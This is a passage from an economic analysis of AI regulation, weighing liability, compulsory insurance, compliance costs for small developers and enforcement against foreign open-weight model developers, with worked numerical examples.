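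But these remedies work through the threat of losing profitable customers, so a developer with a margin of ten cents would still have no reason to be careful. Duties and liability work without that threat, which makes them better suited to a fully commoditized market, while disclosure does more where developers still earn good margins.

Compulsory insurance would make liability effective against firms with few assets. If the toymaker had to hold $50 million of cover, a fair premium would be $1 million a year. The $300,000 safeguard would then pay for itself if the insurer could verify it and lower the premium. An insurer would also want to know which model was in the toy, and could compare claims across many products built on the same model, which no single application firm has the information to do. If no insurer offered affordable cover, however, the requirement would amount to a ban.

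### Cost, entry and enforcement abroad

Strict rules can leave fewer developers in the market. Suppose the developer in the ten-agency example had to spend $50 million to train its model. If the law raised the minimum safety level from 6 to 20, the developer's profit before that expense would fall from $97.25 million to about $48 million, so it would not train the model. Some people would welcome that if the model were dangerous. But if the model only made ordinary errors, such as giving bad advice about cancellations, travellers would lose a useful service to avoid fairly minor harm.

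Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small developers. A $20 million compliance programme would equal about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 19% of the $105 million that CAISI estimates Z.ai earned in 2025. SB 53's revenue threshold spares firms like Z.ai its most demanding rules, even when their models are only months behind the frontier. This is a serious gap if those models can help people develop cyberattacks.

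Enforcement is hardest when the developer is abroad and gives its model away. Under the European directive, a victim can claim from the importer of a foreign product or from the maker's authorised representative in the EU. But if an application firm downloads the weights itself, it may be the only importer. A victim could win a judgment against the foreign developer and still collect nothing if the developer had no assets that could be seized.

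Application firms that expect to pay for their suppliers' mistakes have a reason to prefer suppliers they can recover the money from, even at a higher price. Suppose a free model exposes a firm to expected claims of $100,000 a year, while a developer with assets in Europe would cover half of the same claims. The firm should be willing to pay up to $50,000 a year for that developer's model, even if the two models are equally capable. This would restore some of the margin that accountable developers lose to commoditization.

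A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a private computer won't make that calculation. Rules that apply before release can still help if they lead the developer to leave out dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private. Once the weights are public, fining or suing the developer cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.
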